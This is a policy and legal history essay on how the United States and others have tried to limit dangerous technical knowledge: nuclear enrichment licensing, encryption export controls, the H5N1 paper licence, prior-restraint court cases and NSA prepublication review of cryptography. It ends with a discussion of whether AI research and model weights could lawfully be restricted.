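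Published judgements of how much laser enrichment would help a weapons programme therefore conflict, and outsiders cannot settle the matter while the relevant details are secret. A proper assessment might well favour a licence, for example because the owners might develop the technology in a country with weaker controls if the United States refused one. The NRC acknowledged this possibility but wrote that it does not consider that either. Acton said that the benefits might outweigh the risks, but thought it "crazy" to commercialise the technology before anyone had done a full analysis.

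### Who judges the effect on other countries

Acton believed in 2013 that nobody in the US government was doing such an analysis. The NRC disagreed, writing that other agencies regularly assess which countries and groups are trying to obtain enrichment technology, and that the government had considered the risks of SILEX in 1999, before allowing its transfer from Australia.

The 1999 assessment had a narrower purpose. The law requires such an assessment for any nuclear cooperation agreement, to show that the agreement's controls are adequate and that the other country will not put American help to military use. The NRC wrote that this kind of assessment does not address domestic licensing. The 1999 assessment was 13 years old when the NRC licensed Wilmington and 27 years old when it licensed Paducah. SILEX was at an early stage of development in 1999, so the government could not have known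 much about what a commercial plant would reveal.

The law requires even less for a technology invented in the United States. The inventor must report the discovery to the Energy Department or apply for a patent, and the usual secrecy rules then apply. The NRC was "confident" that the restrictions on Restricted Data were enough to handle such a technology's proliferation risks.

Governments can do more than this. The Energy Department has written proliferation assessments for several of its own projects. One from 1999, on treating a stock of used reactor fuel, covered three technical factors and four policy factors. An assessment of this kind would meet the NRC's objection to relying on companies, because the officials writing it would have access to intelligence. But the Energy Department may not be the best judge of the Paducah plant. It has agreed to sell GLE the depleted uranium that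 the plant will process, and in 2026 it awarded the company $28 million to develop the technology, WKMS reports. The State Department, or a body with no stake in the plant, would be more independent.

As long as no agency has to weigh the technology's spread before a plant goes ahead, limiting that spread depends almost entirely on classification. Classification can keep the design from an imitator, but it cannot hide that a commercial plant is running. GLE has good reason to publicise its success because it needs investors and customers.

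## Publication treated as export: cryptography and the exemption for fundamental research

The US government cannot classify most research, because it does not own or control the work and no law like the Atomic Energy Act makes the results secret. Its main legal tool for restricting unclassified knowledge is export control. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) traces this power to the Export Control Act of 1949, which let officials require licences for technical data as well as products.

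### How knowledge becomes an export

The United States controls exports through two main lists. The State Department licenses weapons and other military items on the Munitions List. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both departments also control technical data about the listed items.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending something out of the country is an export, and so is giving controlled technology or source code (a program as programmers write it) to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a *deemed export*. The rule on deemed exports leaves out object code, the version that a computer runs, presumably because people learn little from reading it. Under *§ 734.15 Release*, technology can pass to a foreigner through a conversation, a letter, or a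 visual inspection that reveals how an item works, so a laboratory tour can be an export. Altman and McGlone pointed out in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* that the 1996 rules treated anyone without citizenship or permanent residence as a foreign national, including an engineer on a work visa.

On a strict reading of export law, a talk at an open scientific meeting is an export, because foreigners may be in the audience. In the late 1970s an employee of the National Security Agency unofficially warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a planned conference talk by Stanford researchers could violate that law. The talk was about public-key cryptography, then a new way for strangers to exchange secret messages. According to the National Research Council, the talk went ahead after Stanford's lawyers had considered the matter.

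### The exemption for fundamental research

The 1982 National Academies panel, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, did not want export law applied to government-funded university research. It accepted that a few projects might meet all four of its conditions for restriction and still not deserve classification. For these "gray areas" it proposed written agreements. Researchers would send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to request changes but no power to order them. The government could also bar nationals of designated countries from the project. The panel said officials should not invoke the export regulations in such cases.

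In September 1985, President Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189, dropped the middle category. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly", as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the agency funding the work must classify it. Agencies should decide this before they award a grant, so they must judge the danger before anyone has a result.

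The directive covers only federally funded work, and its last sentence permits other restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* called this phrase a loophole. A cover memorandum had told Cabinet officers that agencies kept whatever power Congress had given them to control unclassified information. The export control acts are statutes, so the directive did not by itself exempt research from export law. But it has lasted as policy, and FAS reported that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2008 and 2010.

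The export regulations provide the legal protection, which lawyers call the *fundamental research exclusion*. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, as it stood in August 2026, exempts technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It separately exempts anything already published. The 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations gave the example of a scientist whose paper covers a subject that requires an export licence for every country except Canada. The scientist could send the paper to a foreign journal without a licence, because publication would make the results public.

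The exclusion ends at several points:

- Researchers lose it if they accept limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons, though they regain it once the limits expire. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that accepting limits on the nationality of the research team has the same effect.
- A company that decides to keep its results proprietary brings them back under the regulations.
- Controlled technology that someone gives researchers so that they can do the work stays controlled, even if the results are free.
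- The exclusion covers information and software. Equipment and materials still need whatever licence they needed before.
- Encryption software has rules of its own.

Researchers can briefly delay publication to protect a patent without losing the exclusion. They also keep it if they voluntarily submit their work for government review, provided they release the work in line with the outcome. Cryptographers could therefore show their papers to the NSA without bringing them under export control.

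Under these rules, an engineer who explains a controlled, unpublished technique to one foreign colleague may need a licence, but a company that publishes the same technique for the whole world does not. The exemption for published work protects science and speech, and a licence would be pointless for information that anyone can look up. But it depends on whether the work is open, not on how dangerous the result is. Upstream research that could make a controlled capability much cheaper is therefore exempt as long as the researchers publish it. A government that wants to stop such a paper has to classify it, if it has the authority, or persuade the researchers not to publish.

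### Encryption from munition to ordinary product

Encryption received much stricter treatment. During the Cold War the United States and its allies classed it as a munition. Banisar's critical history of the controls, *Stopping Science* (1999), notes that its exporters faced the same rules as exporters of machine guns or tanks. The State Department relied almost entirely on the NSA to decide which products needed a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, courts could not review the decision to put an item on the Munitions List, and officials did not have to consider whether foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. The regulations made exceptions for narrow uses such as cash machines, password protection and pay television.

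Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. Altman and McGlone explain that export control was therefore the NSA's only effective way to limit the strength of encryption abroad. The controls also affected the home market, because companies disliked making one version for Americans and a weaker one for everybody else.

Encryption scrambles a message with a *key*, a string of bits (binary digits), and a longer key is harder to guess. In the first general relaxation of export controls, under a 1992 arrangement with the software industry, the State Department generally allowed exports of commercial products with keys of up to 40 bits.

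In October 1996 the Clinton administration announced that the Commerce Department would take over export controls on all commercial encryption. The move changed less than it seemed to, because the NSA kept its influence, the Justice Department gained a vote, and the availability of similar products abroad still did not count in an exporter's favour. The administration also used the new rules to promote *key recovery*, which lets a third party recover a user's key so that the police can read messages when the law permits. Companies could export key-recovery products of any strength, but could export ordinary 56-bit products only if they promised to develop a recovery system within two years.

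Few customers wanted such products. The government had already tried a similar idea in 1993 with the Clipper chip, whose keys two government agencies would hold, and Banisar reports that only a handful were sold apart from a Justice Department order. So the administration retreated:

- In May 1997 it allowed products of any key length that were designed for financial transactions.
- In 1998 it dropped the promise of key recovery for 56-bit products, which companies could then send to all but embargoed or terrorist-listed countries after one government review. It also let insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants have stronger products.
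- In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government users, again after a review, except in seven countries that it listed as sponsors of terrorism. The rules followed in January 2000.
- In October 2000 it stopped distinguishing between government and private users in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. The same rule, in the Federal Register (2000), released free, publicly available encryption programs from control.

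A further rule (Federal Register, 2002) let companies export mass-market products with encryption keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review.

### Why a limit on key length could not last

The simplest attack on an encrypted message is a *brute-force search*, which tries every possible key until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many.

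The US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), adopted in 1977, used a 56-bit key. IBM's original design used a 128-bit key, which the company shortened after discussions with the NSA. The National Research Council thought some of the agency's other changes had made the standard stronger, but the shorter key weakened it.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that had cost about $250,000. In January 1999 the group combined the machine with a network of computers on the internet and found a key in 21 hours, according to Banisar, who puts the machine's cost at $300,000.

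The table shows how long it would take to find keys of other lengths at the speed of the 1998 search, if each search tried the same fraction of the possible keys before finding the right one.

| Key length | Where the number comes from | Time at the 1998 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | US export limit from 1992 | 3 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES, and the US export limit of 1998 | 56 hours |
| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products, December 1998 | 20 months |
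| 90 bits | Minimum that a panel of cryptographers recommended in 1996 | 110 million years |
| 128 bits | IBM's original design | 30 billion billion years |

Adding a bit to a key takes the user almost no extra computation, but an attacker with a fixed budget can break keys one bit longer each time the price of computing halves. If that takes two years, raising the limit from 40 to 56 bits would hold off that attacker for another 32 years. In practice, the change gained users much less time, because 56 bits was already a weak choice. In January 1996, nine months before the administration offered 56 bits as a concession, the panel of cryptographers had called that length increasingly inadequate.

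The government could have kept raising the limit on key length, but it wanted exported products to be weak enough for the NSA to break and strong enough to protect companies from criminals and foreign spies. A limit can meet both requirements only while the NSA has far more computing power than anyone else who wants to read the messages. By 1998 an advocacy group could break a 56-bit system by trying possible keys. Limits on the computing power used to train AI models, which a later section examines, can also go out of date, though mainly because algorithms improve.

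### Why the controls were relaxed

Exporters were partly right when they said that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1991 the activist Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program, and one of its users put it on the internet, where anyone in the world could copy it. By 1996 a British group was advertising 128-bit web server software that American companies could not match abroad, and the American firm RSA Data Security had announced that it would produce full-strength software in China. But a joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 found that American companies still dominated the world market for encryption software.

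Critics replied that the study underestimated how quickly this could change. Altman and McGlone describe a "first-mover" effect, in which customers stay with the first adequate product, which may then become the standard. If American companies could not offer one, a foreign competitor might take the market and keep it. Companies that wanted the rules changed put the industry's lost sales at hundreds of millions of dollars. Despite the source of that figure, the commercial pressure was real, and bills to relax the controls had support from both parties in Congress.

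Litigation also contributed to the relaxation of the rules, though probably less than the companies' complaints did. Courts disagreed about whether source code was protected speech, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court held in Daniel Bernstein's case that the Commerce Department's rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The administration announced its largest relaxation four months later, but it had begun loosening the rules before the decision, so the decision cannot explain the whole change. The courts' influence is easier to see in the rules of January 2000, which were especially permissive about source code.

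Another reason to relax the controls was that banks, hospitals and ordinary companies needed encryption to protect themselves, and limits on American products left many of them with weak protection. The government answered that strong encryption would also protect criminals and hostile states, and that it should not help the technology spread just because some foreign products existed. The defensive argument for encryption does not apply to laser enrichment, because nobody needs an enrichment plant to defend against other enrichment plants.

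Export controls helped delay the widespread adoption of encryption. Banisar, who opposed them, concluded that the government's whole campaign had delayed it by more than twenty years. The campaign also included pressure on research funding and technical standards, so export control's share of the delay is unclear. The agencies delayed the use of encryption in everyday products, even though knowledge of how to encrypt had been in the open literature since the 1970s.

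### The Dutch licence for a virology paper

The Netherlands made the most prominent attempt to apply export control to a biology paper. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and he announced the result at a conference in Malta in 2011. According to UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate about the work surprised the Dutch government, which saw requiring an export licence as its only way to intervene. American officials had no such difficulty getting involved, and the dispute in the United States was about whether to leave out details of the method.

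The government relied on European Union rules for dual-use items, which covered applied research in the life sciences but not fundamental research. The American exclusion exempts both kinds if the researchers intend to publish. Under the European rules, officials must decide whether a study is fundamental, and scientists may reasonably disagree with them about work that serves both basic knowledge and pandemic preparation.

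Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, then did so under protest. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that he could otherwise have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. On 23 April 2012 the government met international experts to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. Four days later it told parliament that it would grant the licence (Dutch government, 2012). The paper appeared in *Science*.

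The medical centre went to court anyway, because it wanted to overturn the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to require a licence. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would therefore need one in future. An appeal court annulled the ruling in mid-2015 because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the lower court should never have taken the case. The appeal court left open whether the licence requirement was lawful. UNODA and Arms Control Law give different dates for its judgment but agree that it set the earlier ruling aside.

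The licence requirement gave Dutch officials a formal power to stop the paper, which they decided not to use. By the time they had to decide, the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described them in public, so the government was assessing the danger of a manuscript that other scientists already knew about.

### What the rules cover now

Encryption is still on the American control list, which also covers tools for breaking it. BIS's *Key Length* sets the threshold at more than 56 bits for systems in which sender and receiver share a key, and at larger numbers for other systems. The 56-bit limit, once the strongest encryption that most companies could export, is now the point above which the encryption rules apply. Nearly all modern products exceed it. Their makers can usually export them without an individual licence, although some must classify the product, send it to the government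 for review or report sales twice a year.

Published encryption software is exempt from the export regulations in fewer cases than other published work. A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code in electronic form still is. Published object code is exempt only if its source code meets further criteria. Software that is subject to the regulations does not always need a licence, so these rules now burden researchers much less than they did in the 1990s.

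The newest controls concern quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key encryption if engineers can make them large and reliable enough. In September 2024 the Commerce Department added them to its export control list, with thresholds based on error rates and the number of qubits, a quantum computer's basic units. The list also covers related software and technology. The department let employers share the technology with foreign staff in the United States without individual licences, but required reports on staff from certain countries, including China. Published research on quantum computing remains exempt. As of August 2026, the department's general exemption for published material had only two exceptions, one for encryption software and one for files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a firearm or its frame. Both exceptions cover files that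 a machine can use directly, which is also true of published code for training an AI model.

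## When courts allow a government to forbid publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, limits American officials' power to stop a researcher from publishing. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a government order or licence requirement that stops speech before publication. They start from a "heavy presumption" that any such restraint is unconstitutional.

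### How a government can justify a restraint

The government can try to prove that publication would cause grave harm. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court accepted that a government at war might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the Court refused the government's request to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Justice Stewart wrote that the government had to prove publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only one other justice joined that opinion, but later judges have used its wording as the test.

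Courts can also uphold a licensing scheme if it has strict safeguards. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an encryption case, the Ninth Circuit appeals court took three of these from an earlier Supreme Court case. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review a refusal quickly. The government must go to court and bear the burden of proof, though judges disagree about whether this applies to every scheme. Officials also need clear criteria, because officials who can refuse for any reason can punish views they dislike.

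Justice Stewart's test requires that publication "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage," and upstream research fits only the "irreparable" part well. Its harm is indirect, because other people must develop the result first, and it may be decades away. The word "surely" is an even bigger obstacle, because the later work may well fail. If that work succeeds and the danger becomes immediate, the original paper will probably have been in libraries for years.

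### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how hydrogen bombs work. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, nuclear information that is secret from the moment it is created, and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued.

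On 26 March Judge Warren of the federal district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. It covered only the technical passages. As far as Warren knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Warren reasoned that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it "blind alleys". He thought it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. To show how much one missing idea can matter, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left a basic feature of the nuclear chain reaction out of an equation, an omission no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

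The magazine argued that a diligent reader could already find everything in the article. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own hydrogen bomb article the government had cut in 1950, swore in an affidavit for the government that the main concepts were not in the public literature. Judge Warren agreed with Bethe. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but that a later court could correct the mistake, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that publication might contribute to.

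Warren also called the Atomic Energy Act the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, because it specifically prohibits disclosing Restricted Data. But he added that the harm would have justified an injunction even without the statute.

Warren's ruling is the most useful one on this subject to a government that wants to restrain research, because he treated helping another country move faster as a direct and immediate harm. But he read Stewart's test generously. He wrote that the article "could possibly" give a country enough information to speed up its work, and then found that publication "will result" in irreparable damage. The scale of the possible disaster seems to have made up for the uncertainty. The article was also far from upstream research, since it described an existing weapon whose effects nobody disputed.

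In June, the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports, which had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Newspapers had also begun to print guesses about the bomb's design. Warren refused in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979). He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the press had speculated, while Morland gave a detailed account. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports.

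Other newspapers then published the information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site. No higher court reviewed the injunction, so it remains a trial judge's preliminary order, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

Warren had tried to avoid making the order. The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two representatives of the media, but they did not agree to it.

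### The Justice Department's 1978 opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on the law, had already examined the arms-export rules (ITAR) for Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. In its memorandum of 11 May 1978, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, OLC concluded that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional because it was a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas and information without meaningful safeguards.

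The U.S. Department of Justice later explained in a memo that the opinion concerned ideas that scientists and mathematicians had developed in the private sector, without government supervision or support. The opinion therefore did not settle what the government could do about research it funded. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, agreed that the rules were unconstitutional but pointed out that the opinion was internal and bound nobody. The State Department continued to tell at least one cryptographer, Daniel Bernstein, that he needed a licence to export a scientific paper. It withdrew that claim in June 1995, seventeen years after the opinion and only after Bernstein had sued.

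Department lawyers also considered punishing people after publication. *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations*, another of the department's opinions, advised that rules allowing such punishment could cover "a far broader range of conduct" than a licensing scheme. The threat of punishment may deter a researcher, but if it fails, the result is already public by the time anyone is punished.

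### Three cases about encryption programs

In 1994 Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier with encryption source code printed in it. Officials said the book was not subject to the arms-export rules. When Karn asked about a diskette containing the same code, they classified it as a munition.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let that distinction stand. The judge had no power to review the munitions label but could hear Karn's free speech claim, and rejected it because the rule was "content-neutral", meaning that it did not single out speech for the ideas it expressed. The government can justify such rules more easily than it can meet Stewart's test. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, and the decision never bound other courts because it came from a trial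 court.

Bernstein's challenge was more successful. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to show that the export rules were absurd, and he wanted to publish it as a paper, as source code and as instructions in English. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, then struck down the State Department's licensing rules and, in 1997, the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

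On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld that result by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that some practical function does not cancel the protection of speech. It then found that the licensing rules lacked the necessary safeguards:

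- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy.
- They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline disappeared if they referred the application to the President.
- No court could review a refusal.

Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is closer to conduct than to speech because most people who export it want to use it. Nelson thought Bernstein might still have had a good claim about his own academic work but could not challenge the whole scheme.

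The government never argued that spreading encryption was dangerous enough to meet Stewart's standard, so the panel ruled only on how officials ran the licensing scheme. On 30 September 1999, a majority of the circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Other judges may borrow the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it. After the withdrawal, the government relaxed its rules. By 2002, anyone who published encryption source code generally had only to notify the government by email, as its lawyers explained in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

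The firmest precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. A district judge held that the code was too functional to count as protected speech, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code.

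The court said judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would directly reduce them. This test is easier to meet than Stewart's, but still hard to meet with a prediction about where basic research will lead. The court sent the case back so the trial judge could consider the new export rules, without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. Its holding on source code still binds federal courts in its circuit, which includes Ohio.

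### Papers, code and working programs

Ideas in scientific papers have the strongest protection. The 1978 opinion supports this, as does the State Department's decision to back down over Bernstein's paper. The Ninth Circuit panel had "no doubt" that a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would be subject to scrutiny as a prior restraint. The clearest exception is the injunction against *The Progressive*, which concerned the design of a weapon.

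Source code has some protection, but courts also look at what the code does. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible American limits on AI, lists later cases that the government won. One judge upheld an indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions. Other judges upheld limits on computer files for making "ghost guns", homemade firearms that are hard to trace.

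The law on working programs is the least settled. Neither the Ninth nor the Sixth Circuit decided whether object code, the version a computer runs, is speech. A trained AI model raises a similar question. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers, up to trillions of them, that determine how it responds.

### Could the United States classify AI research?

Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous AI and wanted to find out which restrictions would survive in court. They think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them as readable text and discuss them. Courts might protect a company's algorithms less than a university's. They think model weights probably have no protection, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea.

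Mark and Scher concluded that a classification scheme for AI research would lead to classic prior restraints. Stamping a paper "secret" does not stop a private researcher from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers. To enforce an AI scheme the same way, the government would have to meet Stewart's test. Mark and Scher doubted that a speculative risk would be enough, and wrote in September 2025 that AI's destructive power, unlike the bomb's, had not yet been demonstrated. They also found that no agency had the authority to classify such research, so Congress would have to pass a law.

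The argument about weights is the weakest part of this analysis. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they write the Ninth Circuit held to be unprotected. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve it and nobody had given the court evidence of its expressive uses. A future challenger could supply such evidence about weights, for instance by showing that researchers publish them so others can study how models work. A court might well reject that argument, but no ruling cited for the comparison settles the question.

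Their conclusion about algorithms is sounder than the authority they cite for it. They rely mainly on *Bernstein*, which they say is not binding because the government withdrew the case. In fact, the court withdrew the opinion. *Junger* is better support, but under it judges can also weigh what code does. A government might therefore be able to restrict training code while leaving the paper about it free, much as it restricted Karn's diskette but not the book. Such a restriction may not delay a skilled team for long, since the team could write its own code from the paper.

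Congress might also avoid some of the difficulty by requiring researchers to submit certain papers for a brief review, with clear criteria and a quick appeal to a court. Pierce proposed such a limited review for cryptography in 1984. Mark and Scher apply similar reasoning to licences for releasing AI models, but not to research papers. Such procedures would answer the Ninth Circuit's objections to the encryption rules. But officials would still need a lawful reason to refuse a particular paper, and for basic research a court would probably ask again how direct and certain the harm was.

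*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) may be the best precedent for restricting speech whose harm is indirect, and Mark and Scher use it to defend limits on releasing models. The Supreme Court allowed the government to stop an American group from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist organisations, without proof that either was about to attack. But that law prohibited help to particular organisations, whereas a ban on publishing an algorithm would stop a researcher from telling anyone about it.

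Warren's reasoning could help the government too. A judge who believed that a future model might kill millions of people could accept some uncertainty about how much a paper would speed its development. But Warren was considering a weapon design that a statute already covered, whereas a paper on cheaper training makes many kinds of AI easier to build, most of them harmless. Congress could pass a statute covering such papers, but that would not make the harm more immediate.

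Even a valid law would be hard to enforce. Mark and Scher note that prosecutors often avoid trials over leaked secrets because a trial can reveal more of them. They also expect secrecy to be harder to maintain for AI than for nuclear weapons, because people can share AI research and even begin developing AI on personal computers.

Governments that face no such protection for speech can ban a paper, but they are limited by their ability to enforce the ban. They have to learn of the work before it appears and stop everyone else who knows the result or can work it out, including people abroad. Warren's injunction kept *The Progressive* from publishing for less than eight months and became pointless because other people published first.

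## Review before publication by agreement: cryptography in 1981 and 2026

American courts rarely let officials stop a paper, so the government has sometimes asked researchers to hold back. When prepublication review is *voluntary*, the reviewing authority may ask for changes or a delay, but a researcher who refuses breaks no law. Someone who ignores a legal order may face a fine or prison. Some arrangements fall in between, as when a scientist accepts review as a condition of a grant and is then bound to it by a contract with the funder.

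In 1981, the National Security Agency (NSA) and academic cryptographers agreed on a scheme for reviewing research before publication. In 2026, according to press reports, the NSA asked three AI companies for much more.

### Pressure on cryptographers, 1975 to 1980

The NSA reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones, and it saw open research as a threat to both jobs. Pierce explains that a published result might alert a foreign government to flaws in its codes, or expose flaws in American ones. Codes also stay in use for a long time. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), a history written for the National Academies panel on scientific communication, notes that some American equipment then in service dated from soon after the Second World War, while the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030.

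The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to control research funding. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund research on codes, but lawyers at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American basic research, found no basis for this. From 1977 the NSF let the NSA comment on grant proposals, but would not accept objections without reasons.

Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, unofficially warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers about its conference in 1977. He wrote as a member, gave only a home address, and raised the prospect of prosecution for the speakers and the institute. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The government took no action against anyone, but faculty advisers presented some graduate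 students' papers to make sure that the universities would back the speakers legally.

The government also used binding legal orders. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the office warned Davida that revealing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not explain the order, say how long it would last or mention any way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order covering a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

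Both orders, which Pierce attributes to the NSA, caused an outcry in the press. Although the Act gave officials clear authority over patent applicants, the government withdrew both orders within months, Davida's in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. If a mathematician published a paper without applying for a patent, officials had no application to act on.

In a 1979 public speech, Inman said that the government had "too little" power over private work on codes. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), a history of American encryption policy, quotes the speech.

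In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about two grant proposals, from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. The NSA expected publication of their results to seriously harm national security, and invited both men to discuss funding with it directly. The NSF funded both proposals anyway but added a review clause to Adleman's grant. He had to report any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the clause and negotiated different wording. It also thought the clause unnecessary, because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when sending them to other experts for comment.

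### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its members were university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. Wallerstein, writing at the time, says the group had nine members, while Foley says it had more than twenty.

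The group first considered making review compulsory. It rejected the idea partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system, and recommended one on a trial basis:

1. The NSA would decide which research areas it wanted to see, after consulting the professional societies.
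2. Authors working in those areas would send the agency a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
3. The agency would return it promptly, with any request for changes, cuts or a delay, and would explain the request as far as it could.
4. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

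Authors and journals could decline to take part, and they could publish whatever the NSA or the five reviewers advised.

Davida, who had joined the group after his own experience with a secrecy order, was the only member to vote against the plan. In a minority report, he argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

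By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Foley's figure of 25 papers is probably just an earlier count, since it comes from a congressional hearing in March 1982. Cryptographers were then publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency was seeing a large share of the field's work.

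The NSA was still not satisfied. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might be published and do serious damage. It also disliked reviewing manuscripts that journals already had, presumably because editors and referees could read a paper before the agency objected to it.

Pierce wrote in 1984 that the scheme had failed, but Foley argues that the NSA did better by cooperating with academics than by trying to censor them, and that most academics were content for the rest of the decade. Both judgements are reasonable, because the scheme ended a bitter public quarrel but could not stop the paper the agency most feared.

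Review by agreement also depended on conditions that did not last. Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and a reviewing agency that understood the subject as well as they did. The NSA expected commercial interest to draw many more people into the field, and newcomers with no ties to the original group had little reason to submit their manuscripts. For encryption products, the government had export controls, which did not require anyone's consent.

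### The public record of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published research by unreleased models on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the new method of attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to those cryptographers before publishing it. This was voluntary prepublication review, much as the 1981 group had imagined it.

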